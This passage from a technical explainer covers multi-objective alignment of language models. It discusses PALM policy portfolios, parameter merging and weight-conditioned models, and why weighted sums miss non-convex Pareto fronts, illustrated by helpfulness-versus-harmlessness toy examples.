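Evenly spaced weights suit a developer who wants to look at the whole front. A company serving many users can't maintain a model for every possible weight vector, so it needs a few models that together suit everyone. Kim and colleagues designed PALM (Portfolio of Aligned LLMs, April 2026) for this purpose.

Let J_w(π) be the score of policy π on the combined objective with weights w, and opt(w) the best score any policy can get. PALM looks for a small set of policies such that, for every w, at least one satisfies

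$$J_w(\pi) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{opt}(w) - \delta$$

If ε is 0.05 and δ is zero, every user gets at least 95% of the score that a custom-trained policy would have achieved.

**Grid.** PALM starts by choosing a finite set of candidate weight vectors. Kim and colleagues set the largest weight to 1, let each of the others be 0, α, α(1 + μ), α(1 + μ)² and so on up to 1, and then rescale the weights to sum to one. With two rewards, α = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, the larger weight can be 1, 0.83, 0.78, 0.72, 0.65, 0.57 or 0.5, which gives 13 weight vectors counting both orders of the rewards. The nonzero values grow by a fixed percentage because an even grid is too coarse near the edges. With even steps of 0.1, a user with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 might get a policy trained at 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the smaller weight. The grid goes directly from 0 to α because percentage steps alone would need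 infinitely many points to reach zero.

PALM uses a lazy search to avoid wasted training. It trains a policy at a grid point only if the existing policies might not be good enough there. Checking this requires an upper bound on opt(w) at weights where no policy has been trained. Each policy's score is a linear function of the weights, and opt is the maximum of these functions, so it is convex. Between two trained weight vectors, opt therefore can't rise above the straight line joining their scores.

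In the three-answer example, the optimum scores 0.47 at a helpfulness weight of 0.5 and 0.79 at a weight of 1, so the best possible score at 0.9 is at most 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.73. The policy trained at 1 scores 0.70 when the weight is 0.9, which is at least 96% of the best possible score. A developer who tolerates a 5% loss can therefore skip training another policy for that weight. The true loss is 0.3%. PALM also uses two other upper limits based on how large the rewards can get. At each step, it trains a policy at the grid weight with the greatest possible shortfall, and it stops when every grid point is within tolerance.

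Some of the trained policies will be redundant, so PALM prunes them. It repeatedly keeps the policy that covers the most grid points not yet covered, until every point is covered, and drops the rest.

Kim and colleagues prove that for d rewards, the final portfolio contains at most

$$d\left(2 + \frac{6}{\mu}\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{d-1}$$

policies, with ε no more than 2μ and a δ that shrinks as μ and α do. The bound is very loose. With two rewards, μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it allows 556 policies and guarantees only that ε is at most 0.2. In the experiments, a handful of policies did much better than that.

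The table shows the largest shortfall from the best available score across a set of test weights. All three methods kept the same number of policies.

| Task | Rewards | Policies kept | Even weights | Random weights | PALM | Policies PALM tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 2 | 3 | 4.5% | 6.4% | 2.3% | 6–13 |
| Safety | 2 | 4 | 1.0% | 53.2% | 0.04% | 8 |
| General assistant | 3 | 6 | 1.0% | 26.3% | 0.00% | 14 |
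| HelpSteer | 4 | 5 | 14.6% | 41.3% | 6.8% | 11–12 |

For HelpSteer, trying 11 or 12 policies out of a grid of 14,911 avoids most of the work. However, the last column shows that PALM had more policies to choose from, while the even sweep tried only the ones it kept. Kim and colleagues made the comparison fairer by applying the same search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid. On HelpSteer, the grid's worst shortfall was then 9.8%, about midway between the plain even sweep and PALM. On the safety task, the grid matched PALM. Much of PALM's advantage therefore comes from trying extra policies and pruning them well, so a developer who pays for every training run should count the extra runs.

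The percentages also depend on each reward's zero point, since adding a constant to all the scores would shrink the percentages. This matters most for HelpSteer, where the team standardised the rewards to average zero on the starting model's answers.

An example from the safety task shows the problem with equal weights. Asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with all the weight on safety replied that it is not wrong, but that one should consider the ethics. The model with equal weights gave almost the same reply. With the weights PALM selected, about 0.70 and 0.30, the model replied that killing animals for fun is generally considered wrong.

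### Cheaper substitutes for separate training

Several methods avoid separate RL runs altogether. *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, by Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), compares their costs, which for K rewards come to roughly this:

| Method | Models to train | Extra cost in use |
|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | One per weight vector | None |
| Merging parameters | K | A new merge whenever the weights change |
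| One model conditioned on the weights | 1 | Little or none |
| Mixing at decoding time | K | Running K models for every token |

Rame and colleagues proposed rewarded soups in 2023. They train one model on each reward, all from the same starting point, and then take a weighted average of the models' parameters. With two rewards and a coefficient of 0.3, each merged parameter is 0.3 times the first model's value plus 0.7 times the second's. A developer can sweep the coefficient without further training.

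Averaging the parameters of fine-tuned models can produce a working model because fine-tuning from a shared starting point tends to change the parameters only slightly. For small changes, a network's outputs respond almost linearly, so averaging the parameters has nearly the same effect as averaging the outputs. This approximation fails if the models' parameters end up far apart.

**Mixing at decoding time.** Shi and colleagues (2024) run all the single-reward models side by side and, at each step, combine their scores for the next token using the chosen weights. This only approximates the exact optimum, which is a geometric average over whole answers. For example, two models may both be likely to begin with "Yes" but then continue in incompatible ways. The exact average would make that opening less likely, but token-by-token mixing wouldn't, because it uses only the scores for the next token.

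Kim and colleagues used this method for their safety and assistant tasks. In the rabbit example, the equally weighted answer contained errors such as "welfDescriptor" instead of "welfare", which suggests that the mixture can produce tokens that neither model would have generated there.

A single model can cover a range of weights if it takes them as an input. During training, the developer draws a random weight vector for each batch or prompt, gives it to the model, and trains on the sum of the rewards under those weights. At best, the model learns to approximate the optimal policy for every weight vector.

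The methods differ in how they supply the weights. Zhong and colleagues build them into the network. Panacea adds a small trainable update to each weight matrix, in the form UΣVᵀ, where Σ is a short list of numbers that scale the update's components. Eight of these numbers are learned in the ordinary way. The rest are the reward weights themselves, multiplied by a scaling factor that each matrix learns separately. Using one preset factor everywhere made the front much worse. (Zhong and colleagues also prove that Panacea can recover the whole front under certain assumptions, which a later section takes up.)

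Conditional Language Policy, a 2024 method from Google, combines parameter merging with this kind of training. Gupta and colleagues describe it as keeping some separate parameters for each reward and training the model with them merged at randomly drawn weights. Other methods specify the trade-off in the prompt. Rewards-in-Context gives target scores, while Gupta and colleagues give the weights, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2". Their model writes two answers, which are compared by their weighted total reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, then makes the higher-scoring answer more likely.

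How often training draws each weight vector affects which trade-offs a conditioned model learns. When Gupta and colleagues drew mostly extreme weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, the model learned to be either helpful or harmless, with nothing in between. On summarisation, drawing mostly balanced weights made the model's answers cluster around a single trade-off. A conditioned model can therefore accept any weights but behave much the same under many of them, so the developer needs to measure its rewards across the whole range.

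### How close the substitutes come

Early evidence for merging was encouraging. In 2023, Rame and colleagues compared soups with separately trained LLaMA-7B policies on two summarisation tasks. They measured hypervolume as the area between the front and an ideal point, so lower was better. Soups did worse than separate training on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186).

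Later comparisons have been much less favourable to soups. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, soups had a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for the evenly spaced sweep. Both methods had the same two end policies, so the whole difference came from the policies in between. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) offers the explanation that merging single-reward models can produce a policy that does badly on every reward when the models differ greatly. Jiang and colleagues suspect that their small model and short training also contributed.

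Zhong and colleagues found that soups for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness mostly clustered in one corner of the reward space, while Panacea's policies spread out evenly. On Llama-1-7B with two rewards, Panacea also had a better Pareto front than 11 separately trained policies. This is surprising, because no policy should beat one trained to the optimum for its own weights. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one trade-off helps with the others. The separate runs may also have stopped well short of their optimum, in which case longer training might have closed the gap.

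Gupta and colleagues compared substitutes using small PaLM 2 models and roughly equal compute. Their conditioned model had a better Pareto front than rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context and a conditioned model trained with ordinary RL. Soups made from DPO-trained models scored higher at the extremes but gave worse compromises. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge, the conditioned model's win rate was 3 to 15 points higher than those of the alternatives. The comparison included no separately trained policies for intermediate weights, so it ranks the substitutes but doesn't show how much performance each loses relative to such policies.

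On this evidence, a conditioned model is the most promising substitute, and merging is too unreliable to use without checking the results. A developer can still use either one to find a promising range of weights with less compute than a full sweep, and then train two or three separate policies within that range before choosing what to ship.

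## Which trade-offs can a weighted sum never reach?

A weighted sum can never reach a trade-off that doesn't maximise it at any choice of weights. A finer grid of weights helps only when a sweep missed a trade-off because its grid was too coarse. Whether a Pareto front contains unreachable trade-offs depends on the shape of the achievable set.

### Picking one answer outright

The earlier example had three answers, scored on helpfulness and harmlessness: the full answer A at (1, 0), the partial answer B at (0.4, 0.4) and the refusal C at (0, 1). This time there is no KL penalty and the policy must always give the same answer, so the achievable set is just these three points. The next section covers policies that randomise between answers.

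Neither A nor C dominates B, because A is less harmless and C is less helpful. B is therefore on the Pareto front, and it is the only choice for a developer who needs at least 0.3 on both qualities. With a weight of w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, the totals are

$$A: w \qquad B: 0.4w + 0.4(1-w) = 0.4 \qquad C: 1-w$$

Since w and 1 − w add to one, the larger of them is at least 0.5, so B loses by at least 0.1 at every weight. Rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because it is equivalent to changing the weights.

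If B scores (0.6, 0.6) instead, its total is 0.6 for every w, and it wins whenever w is between 0.4 and 0.6. If B scores (0.55, 0.55), it wins only when w is between 0.45 and 0.55. A sweep of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 would miss B even though a weighted sum can reach it, so a gap in a sweep doesn't prove that the front has a dent.

### The sliding line

With two rewards, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Raising the total moves the line outward without changing its slope, and the maximiser is the last achievable point the line touches. In the original example with equal weights, the line passes through B at a total of 0.4 before reaching A and C at 0.5. With three rewards the line becomes a plane, and with more it becomes a hyperplane.

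The proof uses the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every achievable point. Each point h in the hull is an average of achievable points v₁, v₂ and so on, with proportions α₁, α₂ and so on that sum to one. Its weighted total is the same average of their totals:

$$w \cdot h = \sum_i \alpha_i\,(w \cdot v_i) \le \max_i\,(w \cdot v_i)$$

Filling in the hull therefore never raises the best total. Suppose a point h in the hull beats an achievable point v on every reward. Then h has a higher total than v at any non-negative weights that aren't all zero. At least one of the achievable points that make up h has a total at least as high as h's, so v can't have the highest total.

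In the example, the point halfway between A and C is (0.5, 0.5), which beats B on both rewards. No policy achieves (0.5, 0.5), but B is still ruled out because that point lies in the hull. A weighted sum can only find points on the part of the hull's boundary that faces higher rewards. B is a corner of the triangle ABC, but it faces lower rewards.

A weighted sum can still miss trade-offs even when the options are continuous. *Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer* (Grasmair, 2024) gives an example with two costs to minimise, x + y and 2 − x² − y², where x and y each range from 0 to 1. Every point on the edges of that square is Pareto-optimal, so there are infinitely many trade-offs. But the weighted sum selects (0, 0) when the first cost has more weight and (1, 1) when the second does. At equal weights, all four corners tie, and no weights select any other point.

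In *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, Das and Dennis (1997) gave a geometrical argument for this limitation and described it as already well known. In *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008) brought it to RL, using three test problems whose true fronts were known. In *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) state the limit more narrowly. They say a weighted sum can't find *deterministic* policies, which always act the same way in the same situation, if their average returns lie in a concave region of the front (the non-convex region of earlier sections). Engineers call the points in such a region non-supported. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions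 for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) says that access to these points depends on how a designer combines objectives.

A hard constraint can reach B. If the developer asks for the most helpful answer with a harmlessness of at least 0.3, A is excluded and B is more helpful than C. Grasmair notes that this works in general, because a point is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is the best on each objective among the points that do at least as well on the others. But replacing the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ makes B unreachable again, because the multiplier is a weight. For B to score at least as high as A on helpfulness plus λ times harmlessness, λ must be at least 1.5, but for B to score at least as high as C, λ must be at most 0.67.

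### When a weighted sum reaches everything

If the achievable set is convex, every Pareto-optimal point maximises the weighted sum for some non-negative weights. To see why, let v* be a Pareto-optimal point and let B be the set of all points, achievable or not, that beat v* on every reward. B is convex and contains no achievable point, since such a point would dominate v*. A hyperplane can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap, so there are weights for which every point in B has a weighted sum at least as high as that of every achievable point. None of these weights can be negative, because B includes points with arbitrarily high values of each reward, and a negative weight would make their weighted sums arbitrarily low. Points in B can be arbitrarily close to v*, so no achievable point has a higher weighted sum than v*.

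The proof still works if the achievable set becomes convex after adding every point that an achievable point dominates. The set itself can therefore be non-convex on the side facing low rewards.

Grasmair also proves that a maximiser is Pareto-optimal if every weight is above zero, whatever the shape of the set. A dominating point would be at least as good on every reward and better on one, so its total would be higher. Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, proves the stronger result that positive weights also exclude points where a developer could greatly improve one quality with almost no loss in another. With two rewards weighted 0.8 and 0.2, for example, no alternative to the maximiser can gain more than four times as much on one reward as it loses on the other.

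### Zero weights and flat stretches

A convex front can contain points near which the exchange rate between two rewards grows without limit. Suppose the front is a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Starting at (1, 0), giving up 0.00005 of the first reward gains 0.01 of the second, a ratio of 200 to 1, and the ratio is even higher for smaller moves. Only weights of 1 and 0 select (1, 0) exactly. This makes little practical difference to a developer, because Geoffrion shows that under mild conditions positive weights can get as close as desired to any such point.

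Giving a reward zero weight can cause a different problem, because the optimiser may then choose an action that another action dominates. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has an example that includes actions scoring (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). With all the weight on the first reward, these two tie, so an optimiser may return the first action even though the second dominates it. The first action is only *weakly* Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative beats it on every reward. A developer who wants to ignore a reward can avoid this problem by giving it a very small weight instead of zero.

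Where the front is flat, the weights may not determine which point the optimiser returns, even if they are all positive. Suppose part of the front is a straight line from (0.2, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every point on the line has a total of 0.5, and the optimiser may return any of them. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, only the end at (0.8, 0.2) is optimal, and swapping the weights selects the other end. A weighted sum can therefore reach the points in between only as ties, so the developer can't use the weights to choose among them. Qiu and colleagues consider this a serious weakness of weighted sums even on convex fronts.

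### Chebyshev scalarization

Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) replaces the sum with a maximum. It starts from an ideal point z, made up of the best value that each reward can reach on its own, and chooses the point with the smallest value of

$$\max_k\; w_k\,(z_k - r_k)$$

Each term is a weighted shortfall from the ideal, and only the largest one counts.

In the example with B at (0.4, 0.4), the ideal point is (1, 1). B falls short by 0.6 on both rewards, while A and C each fall short by 0 on one and 1 on the other. The largest weighted shortfalls are:

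| Helpfulness weight | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.30 | C |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.60 | B |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.70 | A |

B wins at any helpfulness weight between 0.375 and 0.625. The points with the same largest shortfall form a right-angled corner instead of a straight line, so the corner can reach points where the trade-off curve bends inward.

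The same method can reach any Pareto-optimal point v*. If z is slightly above the best value of each reward and each weight is proportional to 1/(zₖ − v*ₖ), then all of v*'s weighted shortfalls are equal. A point with a smaller maximum weighted shortfall would have to beat v* on every reward, which is impossible because v* is Pareto-optimal. On the flat stretch above, where the ideal point is (0.8, 0.8), each pair of weights selects a different point. For example, weights of 0.75 and 0.25 select (0.65, 0.35).

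Chebyshev scalarization can return a dominated point even when every weight is positive. A fourth answer, D, scoring (0.4, 0.7) would dominate B, but at equal weights both have a largest weighted shortfall of 0.30, because D beats B only on the reward that doesn't set the largest shortfall. Qiu and colleagues prove that a unique minimiser is always Pareto-optimal, so this problem can arise only when there is a tie. They also study a smoothed version that handles weakly optimal points better.

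The largest shortfall in a policy's average rewards is also harder to optimise, because it isn't an average of scores for individual answers and a developer therefore can't give it to PPO or GRPO as an ordinary reward. (A later section covers non-linear formulas applied to each answer's scores.) Qiu and colleagues' method alternates between improving the policy on a weighted sum and moving the weights towards the reward with the largest shortfall, while also estimating the best value of each reward. Their algorithms cover only policies that can randomise. They leave open how to design an efficient algorithm for deterministic policies, where the weighted sum misses some trade-offs.

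### Tests in small environments

*Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, November 2025) compared a weighted sum, Chebyshev scalarization and Pareto Q-learning in two small simulated worlds. All three build on Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. The first two use weights to combine each action's estimates into one number, then choose the action with the best number. Pareto Q-learning uses no weights and tracks many non-dominated combinations of rewards at once.

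In Deep Sea Treasure, a submarine looks for treasure and loses a point for every step. More distant treasures are worth more, and the front is a single large dent with ten points. The two weighted methods trained at 11 evenly spaced weight vectors, and the results are averages over ten trials:

| Method | Front points found | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
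| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

As the theorem predicts, the weighted sum found only the two ends of the front. With later rewards discounted, these were a treasure of 1 with a time penalty of 1 and a treasure of 18.61 with a time penalty of 8.64. Based on these figures, a perfect learner would choose the nearest treasure at treasure weights of 0.3 or less and the farthest at 0.4 or more, so the 11 training configurations could produce only two outcomes.

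The loss barely lowers the hypervolume. The policies at the two ends have 97% of the true front's hypervolume, mainly because Shah and Jeewa measured it from a distant reference point, (0, −50). If they had measured from (0, −10), the same two policies would have about 58%.

Chebyshev scalarization found far fewer points than it can in theory. In most runs it found only the two ends and one other point, which varied between runs. Eleven weight vectors might not cover all ten points even with perfect training, but the way the agent chooses actions probably also contributed. With a weighted sum, the steps already taken lower the total of every remaining plan equally, so the agent can ignore them. They can matter when the score is the largest shortfall, but the agent still judged each action only by its future rewards. Shah and Jeewa suggest that both weighted methods favour certain regions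 of the front, and report that both lost solutions they had found earlier in training.

The second world, Four-Room, has three rewards for collecting different shapes, and nobody knows its true front. The weighted sum did better in this world, with a hypervolume of 71.38 against 49 for Chebyshev. Across 64 weight vectors, it also found more distinct solutions (12 against 9 in the results table, though the text gives 14 and 11). Its solutions clustered around collecting red circles, while Chebyshev's were more varied but rarely scored well on all three rewards. Shah and Jeewa suggest that the weighted sum did better because not all of this front is dented. A method that can reach dents can still do worse overall if it trains badly on the rest of the front.

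Pareto Q-learning came closest to the full front in Deep Sea Treasure, but it couldn't run in Four-Room because its tables would have needed entries for too many combinations of situation and action. It can't be applied directly to RLHF for the same reason, since every partial answer to every prompt is a separate situation for a language model.

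## Does the limit apply to language models, which can randomise?

A weighted sum misses trade-offs only where the front is non-convex, so the limit matters for RLHF only if language models have non-convex fronts. Many alignment papers assume they do. In their work on dynamic weighting, described earlier, Yining Lu and colleagues write that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex fronts and that this is especially serious for language models. Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Soups*, give the same reason for using evolutionary search instead of RL to decide how to merge fine-tuned models. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the trade-offs of an alignment task irregularly, and attributes this to the non-convexity of networks with billions of parameters. Outside language models, *GraphAllocBench* (2026) favours a smoothed form of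 Chebyshev scalarization for similar reasons.

However, Haoye Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) had already proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that if policies can randomise, the set of achievable average rewards is convex. A convex set has no dents, so by the hyperplane argument every Pareto-optimal policy maximises the weighted sum for some weights. Haoye Lu and colleagues say the belief in irregular fronts is more than a decade old and mistaken for such policies. They trace it partly to two reviews of multi-objective RL, from 2013 and 2022, both of which Yining Lu and colleagues cite for their claim.

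Both groups accept that weighted sums can't reach dents. They disagree about whether the dents exist.

### Why randomising makes the achievable set convex

For answers to a single prompt, the proof takes one step. Take two policies, πₐ and π_b, and a third that follows πₐ with probability α and π_b otherwise. An average reward is a sum of scores weighted by probabilities, so for every reward k,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\pi_a+(1-\alpha)\pi_b}[r_k] = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_a}[r_k] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[r_k]$$

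As α goes from 0 to 1, the third policy moves along the straight line between the first two. The achievable set therefore contains the line segment between any two of its points, so it is convex. Averaging over many prompts doesn't change the argument.

In the previous section's example, a full answer scored (1, 0), a refusal scored (0, 1), and a partial answer that no weights could select scored (0.4, 0.4). A policy that gives the full answer half the time and refuses otherwise scores (0.5, 0.5) on average. This beats the partial answer on both rewards, so the partial answer is no longer on the front and the weighted sum should not select it.

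The KL penalty doesn't spoil this, because KL divergence is convex:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\alpha\pi_a+(1-\alpha)\pi_b\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \le \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_a\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + (1-\alpha) D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

If two policies are within a given divergence of the reference policy, so is any mixture of them, so the set of achievable reward pairs under a KL limit is convex too. With a KL penalty instead of a limit, a mixture scores at least as well on both rewards as the matching point on the line between the two policies' scores. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the three answers a probability of one third and β is 0.2. Always giving the full answer has a divergence of 1.10, as does always refusing, while the even mixture of the two has a divergence of 0.41. With the penalty subtracted from both rewards, the two pure policies score (0.78,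 −0.22) and (−0.22, 0.78). Their midpoint is (0.28, 0.28), but the mixture scores (0.42, 0.42).

A language model writes one token at a time, so it may not be obvious that a single model can behave like a mixture of two. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives a construction that works for any policy that can see its own history. For a language model, it sets the probability of the next token t after the text s to

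$$\pi(t|s) = \frac{\alpha\,\pi_a(s)\,\pi_a(t|s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_b(s)\,\pi_b(t|s)}{\alpha\,\pi_a(s) + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_b(s)}$$

where πₐ(s) is the probability that the first policy would have written s. In effect, the model works out from its own text which policy it is following, and carries on. Say the first policy opens with "Sure" 98% of the time, the second does so 4% of the time, and α is a half. The combined model opens with "Sure" 51% of the time, and after that word it gives the first policy 96% of the influence over the next token. It does most of its randomising in the first word.

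Haoye Lu and colleagues proved their result in a harder setting, where actions affect which situations come next and the policy depends only on the current situation. They assumed a finite number of situations and actions, which is also true of text with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length. They note that earlier researchers had similar results for random mixtures of deterministic policies and for policies that depend on past situations and actions.

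### Panacea's theorem

Zhong and colleagues applied the mixing argument directly to language models. They prove that Panacea, their single model that takes the weights as an input, recovers the whole Pareto front with a weighted sum under two assumptions:

1. For every weight vector, training reaches the highest possible value of the combined objective.
2. For any given weight vector, the model can represent every probability distribution over answers.

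Taken literally, neither assumption is easy to satisfy, although Zhong and colleagues consider both to be. Panacea trains a low-rank update to a fixed model. By their count, such an update to a 7-billion-parameter model has nearly 20 million parameters, vastly fewer than the number of possible answers, even short ones. The realistic version of the second assumption is that the model can come close to the distributions that matter, and the theorem doesn't establish how much of the front can still be reached in that case.

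The proof also contains a small error. Zhong and colleagues state that a mixture's penalised score equals the average of the two policies' scores, but with a KL term it can be higher, as in the example above (0.42 against 0.28). This doesn't affect the conclusion about RLHF, because the hyperplane argument only needs a policy that scores at least as high as the average.

### Non-convex in the parameters, convex in the rewards

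Yining Lu and colleagues argue that randomly sampling answers makes the mapping from a model's parameters to its objectives highly non-linear and non-convex. This is surely true, but it describes how hard the model is to train, not the shape of the set of objective values the model can achieve.

Average rewards can be non-convex in a model's parameters even when the front is convex. Suppose a model with one parameter θ gives the full answer with probability sin²θ and otherwise refuses. Its average helpfulness is sin²θ and its average harmlessness is cos²θ. Both rise and fall repeatedly as θ increases, so neither is convex or concave in θ. But they always add up to one, so every achievable point lies on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1). *A Tale of Two Problems* also infers a non-convex front from non-convexity in the parameters when it blames the weighted sum's failure on the size and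 non-linearity of the network. Imperfect training would be expected to produce an irregular sweep even on a convex front.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish between the two kinds of convexity. They accept that the KL-penalised problem is generally non-convex in the policy, and restate it in terms of *occupancy measures*, which for text are how often the model reaches each partial answer and how often it adds each token there. The permitted frequencies form a convex set because the only constraints are linear (a partial answer can't be continued more often than it is reached). Average rewards are linear in these frequencies, and the KL penalty is strongly convex, meaning that it curves by at least some minimum amount in every direction. Each weight vector therefore has exactly one best policy, and varying the weights reaches the entire front.

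Their proof assumes that every situation occurs with at least some minimum probability, so that each set of frequencies corresponds to exactly one policy. This minimum would be tiny for long answers, which probably makes their bounds on SURF's convergence very loose in practice. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the same convexity and points out that the restatement doesn't directly yield a policy update that a developer could implement.

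The front in Jiang and colleagues' proof also consists of *penalised* rewards, whereas developers usually plot raw ones, which can create an apparent dent. In the three-answer example with β = 0.2, putting all the weight on one reward gives averages of about (0.965, 0.025) or the reverse, and an even mixture of those two policies gives (0.495, 0.495). Training with equal weights gives (0.477, 0.477), which is inside the line between the two extremes. But the equal-weights policy scores better than the mixture once the penalty is included, because its divergence from the reference is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the mixture. To check whether a front is dented, developers should therefore compare policies at similar divergence.

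### Why the weights can still act as a switch

Sweeps over the weights often produce two clusters with nothing between them. This can happen even if the front is convex, because a convex front can be made of flat pieces. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, prove that without a penalty the achievable set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, and that deterministic policies occupy all the corners. Qiu and colleagues prove the same for the average rewards of policies that can randomise, and add that strictly positive weights are enough to reach every Pareto-optimal policy.

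However, as the previous section showed, a point inside a flat stretch of the front can only tie for the highest weighted sum, so nearly every weight vector selects a corner. In the example, the front is the line from the full answer to the refusal. The best policy always gives the full answer when the helpfulness weight is above 0.5 and always refuses when it is below 0.5. A policy that refuses 30% of the time ties for best only when the weight is exactly 0.5.

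Haoye Lu and colleagues think much of the weighted sum's bad reputation arises because most RL algorithms favour deterministic policies, while almost all the Pareto-optimal policies in a problem with several objectives are random. The weights that would permit these random policies are impossible to hit in practice, since the smallest error makes a deterministic policy optimal.

Setting a minimum for one reward leads to the same tie. If the developer asks for the most helpful policy with an average harmlessness of at least 0.3, the best policy refuses 30% of the time. The Lagrange multiplier for this policy is exactly 1, but at that value refusing always, never or 30% of the time all score the same, so even the correct multiplier doesn't identify the policy.

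The KL penalty removes the tie by rounding off the flat pieces. It makes the odds between the full answer and the refusal change smoothly with the helpfulness weight w, in proportion to e^((2w−1)/β). The table shows the range of weights for which neither answer is more than nine times as likely as the other:

| β | Range of helpfulness weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | All weights |
| 0.2 | 0.28 to 0.72 |
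| 0.02 | 0.478 to 0.522 |
| 0.001 | 0.4989 to 0.5011 |
| 0 | 0.5 only |

At β = 0.02, sweeping the weight in steps of 0.1 would produce only one mixed policy, at 0.5. At every other weight, one of the two answers would dominate. On a plot, this would look much like a front that the weighted sum can't cover.

Haoye Lu and colleagues proposed a similar fix for RL in general. They added a strongly concave term, such as the entropy of the policy's choices, to every reward, and proved that each positive weight vector then has a single best point, which moves continuously as the weights change. Penalising KL divergence from a uniform reference policy is equivalent to adding entropy, up to a constant. In four simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds each, their algorithm consistently outperformed two weighted-sum algorithms without the term. They tested only weights fairly close to equal, so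 the experiment provides little evidence about the ends of the front.

The drawback of smoothing is that the penalised optimum is not the optimum for the rewards themselves. Haoye Lu and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.02, 0.07, 0.2 and 0.8 on one of the robot tasks. Stronger penalties made training faster and steadier, but at 0.8 the final performance dropped. But *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that with a small KL penalty, the policy concentrates on the answers that are best for the training weights, so it does badly if someone later judges it by other weights. In the example, a policy trained at a helpfulness weight of 0.65 with a tiny β always gives the full answer. If the weights are then swapped, it scores 0.35 where 0.65 was possible.

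The choice of optimiser can also undo the smoothing. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which brings back something close to a switch, as in the two-answer case described earlier.

### Many prompts, one fixed answer each

If a model can't randomise, perhaps because the developer always takes its most likely answer, the dents do exist on a single prompt. But developers measure averages over thousands of prompts, and these averages come close to filling a convex set.

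Suppose 1,000 prompts each have the same three possible answers as before. A model that gives the full answer on 500 of them and refuses on the other 500 averages (0.5, 0.5) without randomness. Changing the split lets it get within a thousandth of any point on the line.

The general result is the Shapley–Folkman lemma. Suppose there are K rewards and the model can choose its answer to each prompt independently. The model can then match any combination of average rewards achievable by randomising, while randomising on at most K prompts and giving fixed answers to the rest. Replacing these random choices with fixed ones barely changes the averages when there are many prompts. For example, with two rewards scored from 0 to 1 and 1,000 prompts, at most two prompts need to change, and each changes an average by at most 0.001. Any dent in the averages is therefore at most about 0.002 deep.

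Differences between prompts also make the switch more gradual. Suppose that on each prompt the full answer gains one point of helpfulness over the refusal. On a mildly risky prompt it loses 0.25 points of harmlessness, so it has the higher weighted sum once the helpfulness weight passes 0.2. On a more sensitive prompt it loses one point and the threshold is 0.5, and on a dangerous prompt it loses three points and the threshold is 0.75. As the helpfulness weight rises, the model answers the mildest prompts first and the most dangerous last. Each prompt still switches at its own threshold, but the average scores across prompts change in many small steps.

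Li and colleagues describe the same pattern geometrically, proving that neighbouring corners of the front almost always differ by a single action in a single situation. If we treat each prompt as a situation and each whole answer as an action, moving to the next corner means changing the answer to one prompt.

This smoothing is arguably better than the kind β provides. Refusing the most dangerous half of the prompts makes far more sense than refusing every prompt half the time. Optimising the weighted sum leads to the first policy without any added mechanism, provided the reward models can distinguish more dangerous prompts from less dangerous ones.

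### Where convexity can fail

The theorems cover average rewards over all the policies in a sufficiently rich class. Real training can fall outside that in several ways.

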